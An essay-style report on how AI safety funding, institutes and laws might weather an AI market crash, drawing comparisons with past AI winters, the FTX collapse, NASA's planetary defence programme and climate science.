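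Renaming could protect some AI safety research. Firms would probably still pay to test whether an AI agent follows instructions, and researchers could call this reliability testing. It is harder to find a name that would persuade a firm to fund research on AI takeover. AI researchers had the same problem after 1987, and many gave up their original aim. Brooks observed in 1991 that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". The groups also came to have less to do with one another. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help run it in 2011, few were interested.

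Measurable results would help too, but safety researchers can't count the catastrophes they have prevented, which is the measure that matters most. They can count how often a monitor catches a model they have trained to deceive people, much as Jelinek counted wrong words. Pierce warned in 1966 that small-scale experiments with language had been "seriously deceptive", and small-scale tests of AI deception may also mislead researchers.

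The Canadian example suggests that long-term funding can be cheap if somebody else pays the salaries. A nonprofit that employs 30 researchers at a full cost of $250,000 each a year needs $75 million to last ten years. If the same people had permanent university posts, a funder could give each of them $20,000 a year for meetings and students, which would cost $6 million over the same period. A funder worried about a winter should therefore help safety researchers into permanent posts now, while universities are still hiring in AI. This approach would suit theorists best, because experiments on the largest models cost far more than $20,000. It might also produce nothing, since long support for Cyc produced little.

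Safety institutes can also learn from the standard ALPAC used. The committee judged translation research by whether it saved money, because agencies had mostly funded it for that purpose. Pierce made the separate case for basic research only after the committee had written its report. A government institute that exists only because officials expect AGI by 2030 could face the same kind of review in 2031. It would be safer if its founding documents also gave it work that is useful without AGI, such as testing the AI that hospitals and banks already use. Institutes may not do this because bold, specific promises often bring in more money at first, as Cooper's success shows.

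The history of AI winters is a reason to pursue basic research that does not depend on current methods, because small groups can continue it with little money. It is also a reason to follow Ord's advice to start building lasting institutions before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive.

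## Which funders, institutes and laws would last

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one fortune. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give through their foundation Good Ventures, which relies on Coefficient Giving to choose its grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $566 million of AI safety grants in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving made $409 million, or 72%. The list counts some money twice because some funders give through others.

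Manifund's projections for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54%. But Moskovitz's fortune, which funds Coefficient Giving, also supplies some of the other funders' money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's older funders, recommended $63 million of grants in its main round this year, and $29 million of that came from Moskovitz.

### How much grantees depend on one funder

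Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing an organisation's dependence on its main funder by asking whether anyone else could take over most of its budget if that funder left. He thinks nobody could do this for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. One programme officer's judgement can then decide whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He acknowledges that he has an interest in there being more large donors, because he runs a firm that advises them.

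Recent grants have made the main funder harder to replace. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These grants fund the two groups until about 2028 or 2029, when donors may be losing patience if AGI has not arrived. To replace Coefficient Giving, another funder would have to provide about $35 million a year for Redwood alone, more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 114 organisations.

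Smaller funders can be unreliable even in a boom. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. The research nonprofit FAR.AI looks better protected, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters. But one of them, the AI Safety Fund, now appears to be winding down, and another is Coefficient Giving.

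### Donors who own AI shares

Several of the largest donors would lose money in the same crash. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The stake's value still depends on Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

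The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the field's second-largest funder this year, with about $250 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defence against biological and computer attacks. As of November, it had not published a list of these grants.

The seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the share price of $83 that Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November, the day before trading began. But Canelakes (2026) reports that the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year.

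Two other funding sources are more certain. Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, although it has not announced when the fund will pay out. Employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring. Some will then use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

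The value of the Anthropic founders' giving pledge changes too fast for anyone to budget with it. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. By October it was nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). *Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives a low of $73.85 a share on 25 November and a record close of $121.04 on 3 December. At those prices the pledge was worth about $100 billion and $163 billion. That rise of some $64 billion was about 34 times what Manifund expects the whole field to receive this year.

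Anthropic's shares often move with the rest of the industry, but the link is loose. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes how they fell about 10% on their second day of trading, when large technology and chip companies also fell. The following Monday, the Nasdaq index rose about 6% while Anthropic slipped 1.4%.

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, keeps 60% of it in AI shares and gives away 5% a year, or $500 million. If the AI shares fall 70%, from $6 billion to $1.8 billion, the donor has $5.8 billion left, and 5% of that is $290 million, a cut of 42%. Suppose also that the donor had already committed $250 million of that year's money to multi-year grants and still pays it. That leaves $40 million for renewals and new grants instead of $250 million, a cut of 84%. Organisations whose grants expired that year would suffer most, however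 good their work was.

A fall of that size has near precedents. Nvidia's share price fell 60% in 2022 (Todd, 2024, *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*). A second donor protects an institute from such a fall only if that donor's wealth is not in AI shares. An institute with two equal donors loses 42% of its income if both hold AI shares and cut their giving by 42%, but 21% if only one does.

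Safety donors still have a good reason to hold AI shares. If transformative AI is close, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have the most money when they most need it. But if progress stalls, the shares will leave them with the least money, so donors who hold them are betting that transformative AI will arrive soon with their investments as well as their grants.

Some organisations refuse money from the AI industry. METR takes none from AI companies or their executives, so it cannot benefit from the founders' pledges. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes none from major AI companies or their employees. These rules are meant to protect independence. They reduce income during a boom, but they also limit how much funding the organisations would lose in a crash.

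### What happened when FTX failed

AI safety lost a large donor in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX had paid for the Future Fund, which started that February and said it would give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a day after the fund's staff resigned.

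Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others had to return grants because a bankrupt company's estate can reclaim recent gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation that year. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reports that this stake was sold for $884 million to repay customers. People who had left their jobs to start projects with Future Fund money had to compete for much less funding.

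Coefficient Giving, the largest remaining donor, also had less to give because Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. It had already cut its planned giving to the charities recommended by GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. After FTX failed, it invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for help, but paused most new commitments on AI and other catastrophic risks while it decided how much stricter to be about grants.

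Funding recovered quickly after FTX's bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion this year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and the field recovered during the largest surge of interest in AI ever. Donors would have much less reason to fill a gap after a stall. A crash in AI shares would be less damaging than FTX's collapse in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of shares that Anthropic's employees had earned honestly.

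### Spending now or keeping reserves

Coefficient Giving has decided to spend faster. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors, and thinks organisations must grow before that money arrives if they are to use it well. Hiring and planning take time, so it considers a grant today worth more than the same grant in two years. It adds that most of its work is worth doing even if AI takes much longer. The argument about new donors depends on them giving what they have pledged, and most of that money is in AI shares.

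Economists have a standard model for how fast to use up a fund, which Frank Ramsey published in 1928 and which Phil Trammell has applied to philanthropy. In a simple version, grants do good only in years before AI arrives, and doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of good. The donor should then divide the fund among future years in proportion to the chance that AI will not have arrived by then. This gives a short rule for the present year:

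share of the fund to spend = 1 / average number of years until AI arrives

Under these assumptions, the rate of return on investments doesn't affect how much the donor should spend now. A higher return rewards waiting, but it also makes the donor richer and so able to spend more now, and the two effects cancel.

A donor who expects to wait three years on average should spend a third of the fund this year. If the donor instead gives that view a probability of 80%, and gives 20% to an average wait of 30 years, the combined average rises to 8.4 years (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30). The share to spend this year then falls by almost two-thirds, to 12%.

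Spending 12% of the remaining fund each year for three years would use up about 32% of it, near the bottom of the 30 to 50% that Manifund has urged large donors to give away by the end of 2029. Coefficient Giving may also be close to the rule. Transformer's figures in March implied that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion, so $1 billion for AI safety is roughly a tenth of his fortune, not counting his giving to other causes.

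The rule doesn't account for research staying useful in later years, which favours spending faster, or for organisations wasting money when they grow too quickly, which is a reason to slow down. It also treats donors and grantees as one, but a donor's savings don't help an institute if the donor loses interest.

An institute needs its own reserve for that. If an institute with $20 million in the bank receives and spends $10 million a year, then loses 60% of its income, it must draw $6 million a year from its reserve, which will last three years and four months. If it cuts its spending to $7 million straight away, the reserve will last six years and eight months, which is longer than many slumps.

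### Institutes that closed or changed their names

Money would not have saved Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, because its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, could shut it by refusing to let it hire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it produced much early work on AI risk. It still had willing donors when the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

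OpenAI's superalignment team lasted less than a year. In July 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years on controlling superintelligent AI. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That October it also closed a group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. The teams had no outside funder or legal duty that could have kept them going once OpenAI's leaders changed their priorities.

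The two government institutes have lasted better, because even officials with no interest in existential risk wanted someone to test models. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In the United States, a new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and Manifund notes that it is now working with two federal research agencies on grants for interpretability and control. This contradicts Remmelt's claim in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that the United States was "demolishing" its institute.

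Both institutes nonetheless depend on ministers' support. Britain's institute has attracted partners for its Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. But they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which might all cut back in the same crash.

### Reports and laws with regular duties

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate advisers. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well safeguards work, so it would have evidence to cover even in a year when the best models had not improved.

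More countries take part in the report than fund it. The British institute supplies the secretariat, so the British government could end the report by withdrawing a few staff. Both editions were also timed for international AI summits, which governments might stop holding if they lost interest.

Laws are harder to abandon because someone has to repeal them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. An Illinois law also takes effect that month. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

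The Illinois audit requirement may be the most durable of these duties. Once developers have to hire auditors every year, some safety specialists will have paying customers whether or not AGI looks close, and auditing firms will have a commercial reason to oppose repeal. But the audits could turn into paperwork that companies buy as cheaply as they can.

A crash would widen a gap in the state laws. New York's rules and California's strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI would stay above that threshold even if it lost nine-tenths of its revenue. But a start-up with almost no revenue could buy a bankrupt company's data centre, train a powerful model there, and escape many of the duties that applied to the previous owner. Congress could also override all three laws with a single act.

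The European Union's AI Act has the broadest scope. It covers AI in hiring, medicine and policing as well as the most capable general models, so regulators would have plenty to do even if AI never improved again. All 27 member countries have to help enforce it. But the EU has already postponed the requirements for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, even though AI was booming. Governments are more likely to delay such a law than to repeal it.

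| Body or law | Source of money | Work in a quiet year | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly the British government | Testing models, especially for security | Ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | Tests and standards | The administration or Congress |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain, for the secretariat | Reviewing new evidence | Britain, or governments that stop taking part |
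| California's SB 53 | Existing state offices | Collecting incident reports | The state or Congress |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state financial regulator | Checking safety plans and reporting on developers | The state or Congress |
| Illinois's audit law | Developers, who must hire auditors | Annual audits | The state or Congress |
| EU AI Act | EU and national budgets | Policing everyday uses of AI | EU governments and Parliament together |

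New York's AI law could become more durable. It gives oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. If the office charged AI developers the same way, it would not have to compete for money in each state budget.

### Repairs and their price if AI arrives soon

Reserves are the most expensive fix. If 20 important institutes each spend $10 million a year, two years' reserves for all of them would cost $400 million, about 22% of what Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. If transformative AI arrived in 2028 and the reserves were still unspent, $400 million of safety work would not have been done. The institutes could spend some of the money on computing power at short notice, but they could not train researchers that quickly. Building the reserves over four years would take about 5% of the field's present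 income each year.

Protecting grants they have already promised costs donors much less. They can sell enough shares to cover each grant on the day they award it. The donor in the earlier example would move $250 million into cash. If AI shares then fell 70%, this would save $175 million. If they doubled, the donor would miss a gain of $250 million, less than 2% of a fortune that had grown to $16 billion.

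Finding a second funder for each institute mostly takes time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its first round with two main donors this year, and the chief executive of the company that organises the process said this had caused confusion and delayed decisions. Lewars raises a more serious objection to his own proposal, which is that when several funders can act alone, a harmful project needs the support of only the most optimistic one. He thinks a handful of large funders who compare their assessments would avoid most of this danger. Urgent projects should still take money from whoever offers it first, and look for a second funder when the grant comes up for renewal.

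Anthropic's founders could turn part of their pledge into an irrevocable gift once they are free to transfer their shares. This would not hurt safety work if AI arrives soon, and it would probably make the money available sooner. An institute moving into a university should first get a written promise that it may hire and raise money for a fixed number of years, which takes a few weeks to negotiate.

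Amending the state laws to cover anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model, whatever their revenue, would cost little money, but it would take legislators' time and give the laws' opponents a chance to weaken them. Advocates may do better to wait until a legislature is already revising its law.

These weaknesses support Ord's case for preparing for a wide range of dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for institutions that are useful even without AGI. People who work as if transformative AI will arrive soon could adopt most of the fixes without giving up much, but building large reserves would require them to give up more.

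## How planetary defence has kept its funding and attention

An asteroid or comet more than a mile wide hits the Earth only once every few hundred thousand years. Even so, NASA has paid astronomers for about thirty years to look for dangerous ones. This work, now called planetary defence, has continued despite ridicule, public false alarms and a missed legal deadline.

### From the dinosaurs to a search

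In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had caused the extinction. Many geologists resisted the idea until 1991, when researchers linked the extinction to a huge buried crater in Mexico.

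Astronomers then had to persuade officials that the danger still mattered. Clark Chapman's *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999) gives the main argument. Multiplying the tiny chance of a large collision by the number of people it would kill gives an average of hundreds of deaths a year, about as many as some ordinary natural hazards cause.

In the early 1990s Congress asked NASA how to find near-Earth objects faster, and NASA responded with the Spaceguard Survey report (Morrison, 1992). At the discovery rate of the time, a nearly complete census of large asteroids would have taken several centuries, but a worldwide network of telescopes could cut that to about 25 years. According to NASA's summary of the findings, *The Spaceguard Survey*, the greatest risk came from objects more than a kilometre wide. If astronomers found one on a collision course, people would generally have at least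 several decades to respond.

Few people took the plan seriously. Journalists treated asteroids as a joke, and one NASA head of space science thought the hazard had no scientific importance. Morrison (2002) told a House committee in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that ten years earlier hardly anyone outside the committee had supported the work.

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year ahead, so they were watching with telescopes around the world. Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, led a committee that updated the Spaceguard plan the following year. But NASA was still spending only about $1.5 million a year on searches in May 1998, when it promised Congress it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within about ten years.

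One expert calculated in 1999 that discoveries would have to come about eight times as fast to meet the goal. Searches improved so much that NASA had nearly met it by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

### A legal target without money

In 2005 Congress turned to smaller objects with the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020 but provided no money. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) shows that the search received less than $4 million a year for the next five years, less than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel.

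Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, argues that asteroid searches got funding when they became useful to people with other aims. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find more asteroids. Three years later, NASA asked for twice as much money because it planned to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. The last two rows of the table come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), and none of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

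| US financial year | NASA's planetary defence budget | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | About $1.5 million | A few telescope searches |
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searches under the unfunded 2005 law |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Plans to move an asteroid near the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | A spacecraft to test deflection |
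| 2026 (requested) | $304.2 million | A space telescope, NEO Surveyor |
| 2028 (projected) | $81 million | Running NEO Surveyor after its launch |

On 15 February 2013 an 18-metre meteor that nobody had seen coming exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. Dreier points out that the White House had already finalised its request for the larger 2014 budget, so the request was not a response to Chelyabinsk.

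An audit in 2014 found a single official managing a loose collection of projects. In January 2016 NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which pays for searches, warns the government of possible impacts and works with other countries. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that the office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and some part-time staff.

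The office also funded the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 32 minutes. A change of 73 seconds would have counted as success. Congress had begun paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory in charge had no other planetary missions lined up.

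A push like this works only if astronomers find the asteroid early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 3,200 kilometres in ten years, and up to three times as far once the change in its orbit builds up. That could be enough for it to miss the Earth, whose radius is about 6,400 kilometres. With one year's notice, the same push moves the asteroid only a tenth as far.

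NASA missed the 2020 deadline. It had found about 40% of the 140-metre objects by January 2019 and 45% by April 2025. At that pace it would reach 90% in about 2080. These percentages depend on an estimate of how many such objects exist. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General put the share found at about 10%, but its 2025 audit gives 24% for the same year, probably because NASA had revised its estimate of the total.

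### The false alarm of March 1998

Brian Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid observations. On 11 March 1998 he announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would probably pass some 46,000 kilometres from the Earth in October 2028. His press note said a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". Other astronomers worked out from his figures that the chance of a collision was at least one in a thousand. Time's *Asteroids* quotes Jack Hills, an astronomer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as saying "It scares me" after the announcement.

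Marsden had not asked anyone outside his centre to check the calculation. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) requested his data, received it about two hours later and took 15 minutes to confirm that the chance was effectively zero. The one-in-a-thousand figure was based on the assumption that the asteroid could be anywhere in a circle around the Earth, but its possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide, and the strip missed the Earth.

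Marsden did not withdraw the warning that evening, so the story kept spreading worldwide for another day. On 12 March JPL astronomers found 1990 images of the asteroid, and JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) put the closest approach at about 600,000 miles.

Astronomers disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong. Sawyer reported at the time, in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, that most thought the scientific process had worked, since Marsden's alert led people to search for old images. Chapman calls this view a myth. Observations made by early 1998 were already enough to rule out a collision in 2028, but nobody had the job of doing the calculation. Chapman's account is more convincing, because the possible impact was 30 years away and Marsden could easily have waited a day for a second opinion.

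Within about a year, Marsden's centre was releasing more of its data sooner, and researchers elsewhere were routinely checking new asteroids. NASA had also asked astronomers to tell its officials about a predicted impact 24 hours before telling the public.

Too much discretion also caused trouble. In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth some decades after 2027. He gave colleagues two weeks to check his paper, then posted it on his website without announcing it. The moderator of an internet forum found it and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers picked up the story.

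That June, Milani went to a conference in Turin with a result for a third asteroid and kept the result under an opaque sheet. He asked the astronomers there to agree on rules for publishing such results, and promised to follow them. On the last day he removed the sheet. The result didn't need a special review under the new rules, because the asteroid was too small and too unlikely to hit.

The false alarm of 1998 does not seem to have hurt the field's funding. NASA adopted its ten-year goal two months after it and opened a programme office the same year. Asteroid impacts also became the second most common subject of public messages to NASA's head. Hollywood released two films about cosmic impacts that summer, so the false alarm explains only part of this support and attention.

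### How the Torino Scale works

The Turin meeting also endorsed the Torino Scale, designed by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scale combines the chance of a collision in the next hundred years and the damage it would do into one whole number for the public.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The object is too small or too unlikely to hit |
| 1 | A routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern |
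| 2 | A fairly close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3–4 | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
| 5–7 | A serious threat, but still uncertain |
| 8–10 | A certain collision with local, regional or global effects |

The impact probability that separates levels 0 and 1 depends on the asteroid's size. It is about one in a million for an asteroid a kilometre wide. For objects less than about 100 metres wide, it is one in a thousand, as Binzel explains in Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*. A scale cannot correct a wrong probability. For example, Binzel rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 on an earlier five-point version because he relied on Marsden's figures.

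Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres wide, is the only object ever to reach level 4 on the Torino scale. In December 2004 astronomers published rising odds that it would hit the Earth on 13 April 2029, reaching 2.7% on 27 December. Images from earlier that year then ruled out a collision on that date. The public paid little attention, since the Indian Ocean tsunami had struck the day before the odds peaked. In 2005 astronomers changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029, close enough to see without a telescope.

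### Why the odds for 2024 YR4 rose and then fell

Under rules agreed by 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, notifies the United Nations about any object wider than about ten metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which was 40 to 90 metres wide, crossed that threshold in January 2025, with a possible impact in December 2032.

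NASA's estimate of the chance of impact was 1.2% on 27 January and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the chance as 0.004%, or one in 26,000.

The odds of a collision often rise in this way before they fall. Suppose an asteroid's possible positions on the day of the possible collision form a line 83 times as long as the Earth is wide, and each position is equally likely. If the Earth is on the line, the chance of a collision is 1 in 83, or 1.2%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

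NASA prepared people for either outcome when asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 2.3% chance of hitting Earth. Its post, reproduced in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), explained that the chance might keep rising or that astronomers might rule out a collision, as they had for many other objects. The press still called the asteroid a "city-killer", but the fall in the odds looked like the expected result of more observations, unlike the 1998 correction, which had looked like a mistake. In *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, Binzel predicts that low Torino Scale ratings will become common and not particularly newsworthy as telescopes improve.

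### What kept the money coming

Most of the recent money has gone to NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that will detect dark asteroids by their heat and find some that the Sun's glare hides from ground-based telescopes. NASA plans to launch it between September 2027 and June 2028. NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows the sunshade, one of the telescope's largest parts, in a clean room in October. NASA aims to complete 90% of the survey within 12 years, so it may meet the 2005 law's target around 2040, twenty years late.

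Underfunding the telescope early on made it more expensive. NASA expected it to need $174.2 million in 2023 but provided only $90 million. The estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped by about two years.

NEO Surveyor has since survived two attempts to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. The White House tried to cut science by 47% in 2026 but still requested $266.3 million for the telescope, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million. It also provided $20 million for a mission to Apophis that the White House wanted to cancel. The next request would have cut science by 46%, according to *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026). In May a House committee again rejected the deep cuts and proposed at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (SpacePolicyOnline,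 *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

The legal target brought in almost no money for five years, but it eventually helped because auditors and legislators could criticise NASA for missing a specific number. In 2020 auditors urged NASA to ask Congress for the money to meet the target. In 2022 Congress ordered the agency to prioritise NEO Surveyor and report every year until it had found 90% of the objects. Vaguer goals are much harder to enforce in this way. The 2025 audit noted that nobody could measure progress towards one of NASA's other aims, to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation".

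Low costs and equipment borrowed from other sciences also helped keep the search going. NASA reused a space telescope built to study stars and galaxies, and found 215 near-Earth objects with it before retiring it in 2024. Despite its scientific value, the search was not a priority. It competed with planetary exploration missions, and many planetary scientists thought applied work deserved less money.

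Visible events kept the public interested. In a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Yet the planetary defence budget barely changed after comet fragments hit Jupiter in 1994, and the largest increases paid for particular spacecraft.

The field's dependence on those spacecraft is a weakness. In 2025, NASA planned to spend $346.3 million on planetary defence in 2027, with 88% going to NEO Surveyor. Everything else would receive about $41 million, almost the same as in 2014 and worth less after inflation. The total would then fall to $81 million in 2028, and the audit warned that NASA might launch no further planetary defence missions.

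### How far the comparison with AI holds

Astronomers can calculate the odds that an asteroid will hit Earth because they understand gravity well and anyone with the observations can repeat the calculation. Three centres independently arrived at the final figure for 2024 YR4. AI forecasters have no comparable equations. Outsiders could not check much of METR's evidence on Anthropic, and well-informed forecasters' central estimates of when transformative AI will arrive are about twenty years apart.

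Chapman wants astronomers to include the chance of their own mistakes in the odds they publish. He thinks it irresponsible to insist on odds smaller than about one in a billion, because a computer error is far more likely than that. Most of the uncertainty in AI forecasts comes from the chance that the forecaster's whole method is wrong. An AI version of the Torino Scale would therefore make a personal judgement look like a measurement.

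Asteroid work also stays useful for longer than AI safety testing. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century, whereas a safety test of this year's AI model may reveal little about next year's.

Nobody makes money from the asteroids themselves, so no company pays lobbyists to play down the danger. Some people do gain from the response, and in the 1990s critics questioned why weapons scientists had become so interested in asteroids just as the Cold War ended. But those scientists wanted governments to spend more on protection, whereas AI companies earn their income from the technology that safety researchers worry about, and strict limits could cost them billions.

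The AI industry has also made safety research better funded than planetary defence. Manifund projects $1.85 billion for AI safety this year, about six times NASA's planetary defence request. A market crash could take away much of the AI safety money, whereas planetary defence depends on Congress, which has been slow to pay but has no reason to stop when technology shares fall.

Nobody can count how much of AI is safe, but legislators could still set countable targets, as they did for asteroids. A law could require suppliers to screen 90% of synthetic DNA orders by 2030, or require 90% of hospitals and power companies to pass an outside security test. Officials could report the figures every year whether or not AI was still improving. Firms might choose the easiest test that counted, a problem that doesn't arise when astronomers count asteroids. The 2005 law suggests that legislators should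 fund a target when they set it.

The rules for issuing warnings would be easier to copy. AI evaluators could agree in advance which results they would report to governments, and ask outsiders to check surprising results before reporting them. The AI Futures Project could have spent a few days on outside checks before publishing its hasty November forecast, with little downside. Milani's experience suggests that evaluators should announce when a review is under way, so that nobody can accuse them of a cover-up.

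The history of planetary defence supports Ord's advice to start building institutions early. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures where governments can count the results. It is less encouraging for campaigners who hope to win lasting restrictions after a single dramatic event, since neither the collisions with Jupiter nor the Chelyabinsk meteor led to much funding by itself.

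## How climate science has lasted under doubt and attack

Few people oppose planetary defence, whereas climate scientists have spent decades telling governments that a rich industry's main product is dangerous. That makes their position closer to that of AI safety researchers. Their field has kept going for more than sixty years. Its best-known measurements began in 1958, when Charles David Keeling started recording carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii.

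### Keeling's struggle for money

In the mid-1950s Keeling found that air far from cities and forests almost always contained about 310 parts per million of carbon dioxide, while a Scandinavian network of 15 stations kept getting readings that changed from day to day. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* explains that Keeling measured more accurately and sampled cleaner air. By 1960 he had shown that the carbon dioxide level was rising.

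The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) describes how often the record nearly ended.

| Year | What went wrong | What kept the record going |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | An international research programme ran out of money | A colleague gave up about $10,000 of his own funding |
| 1963–64 | Congress cut science budgets | The National Science Foundation paid, after a gap in the data |
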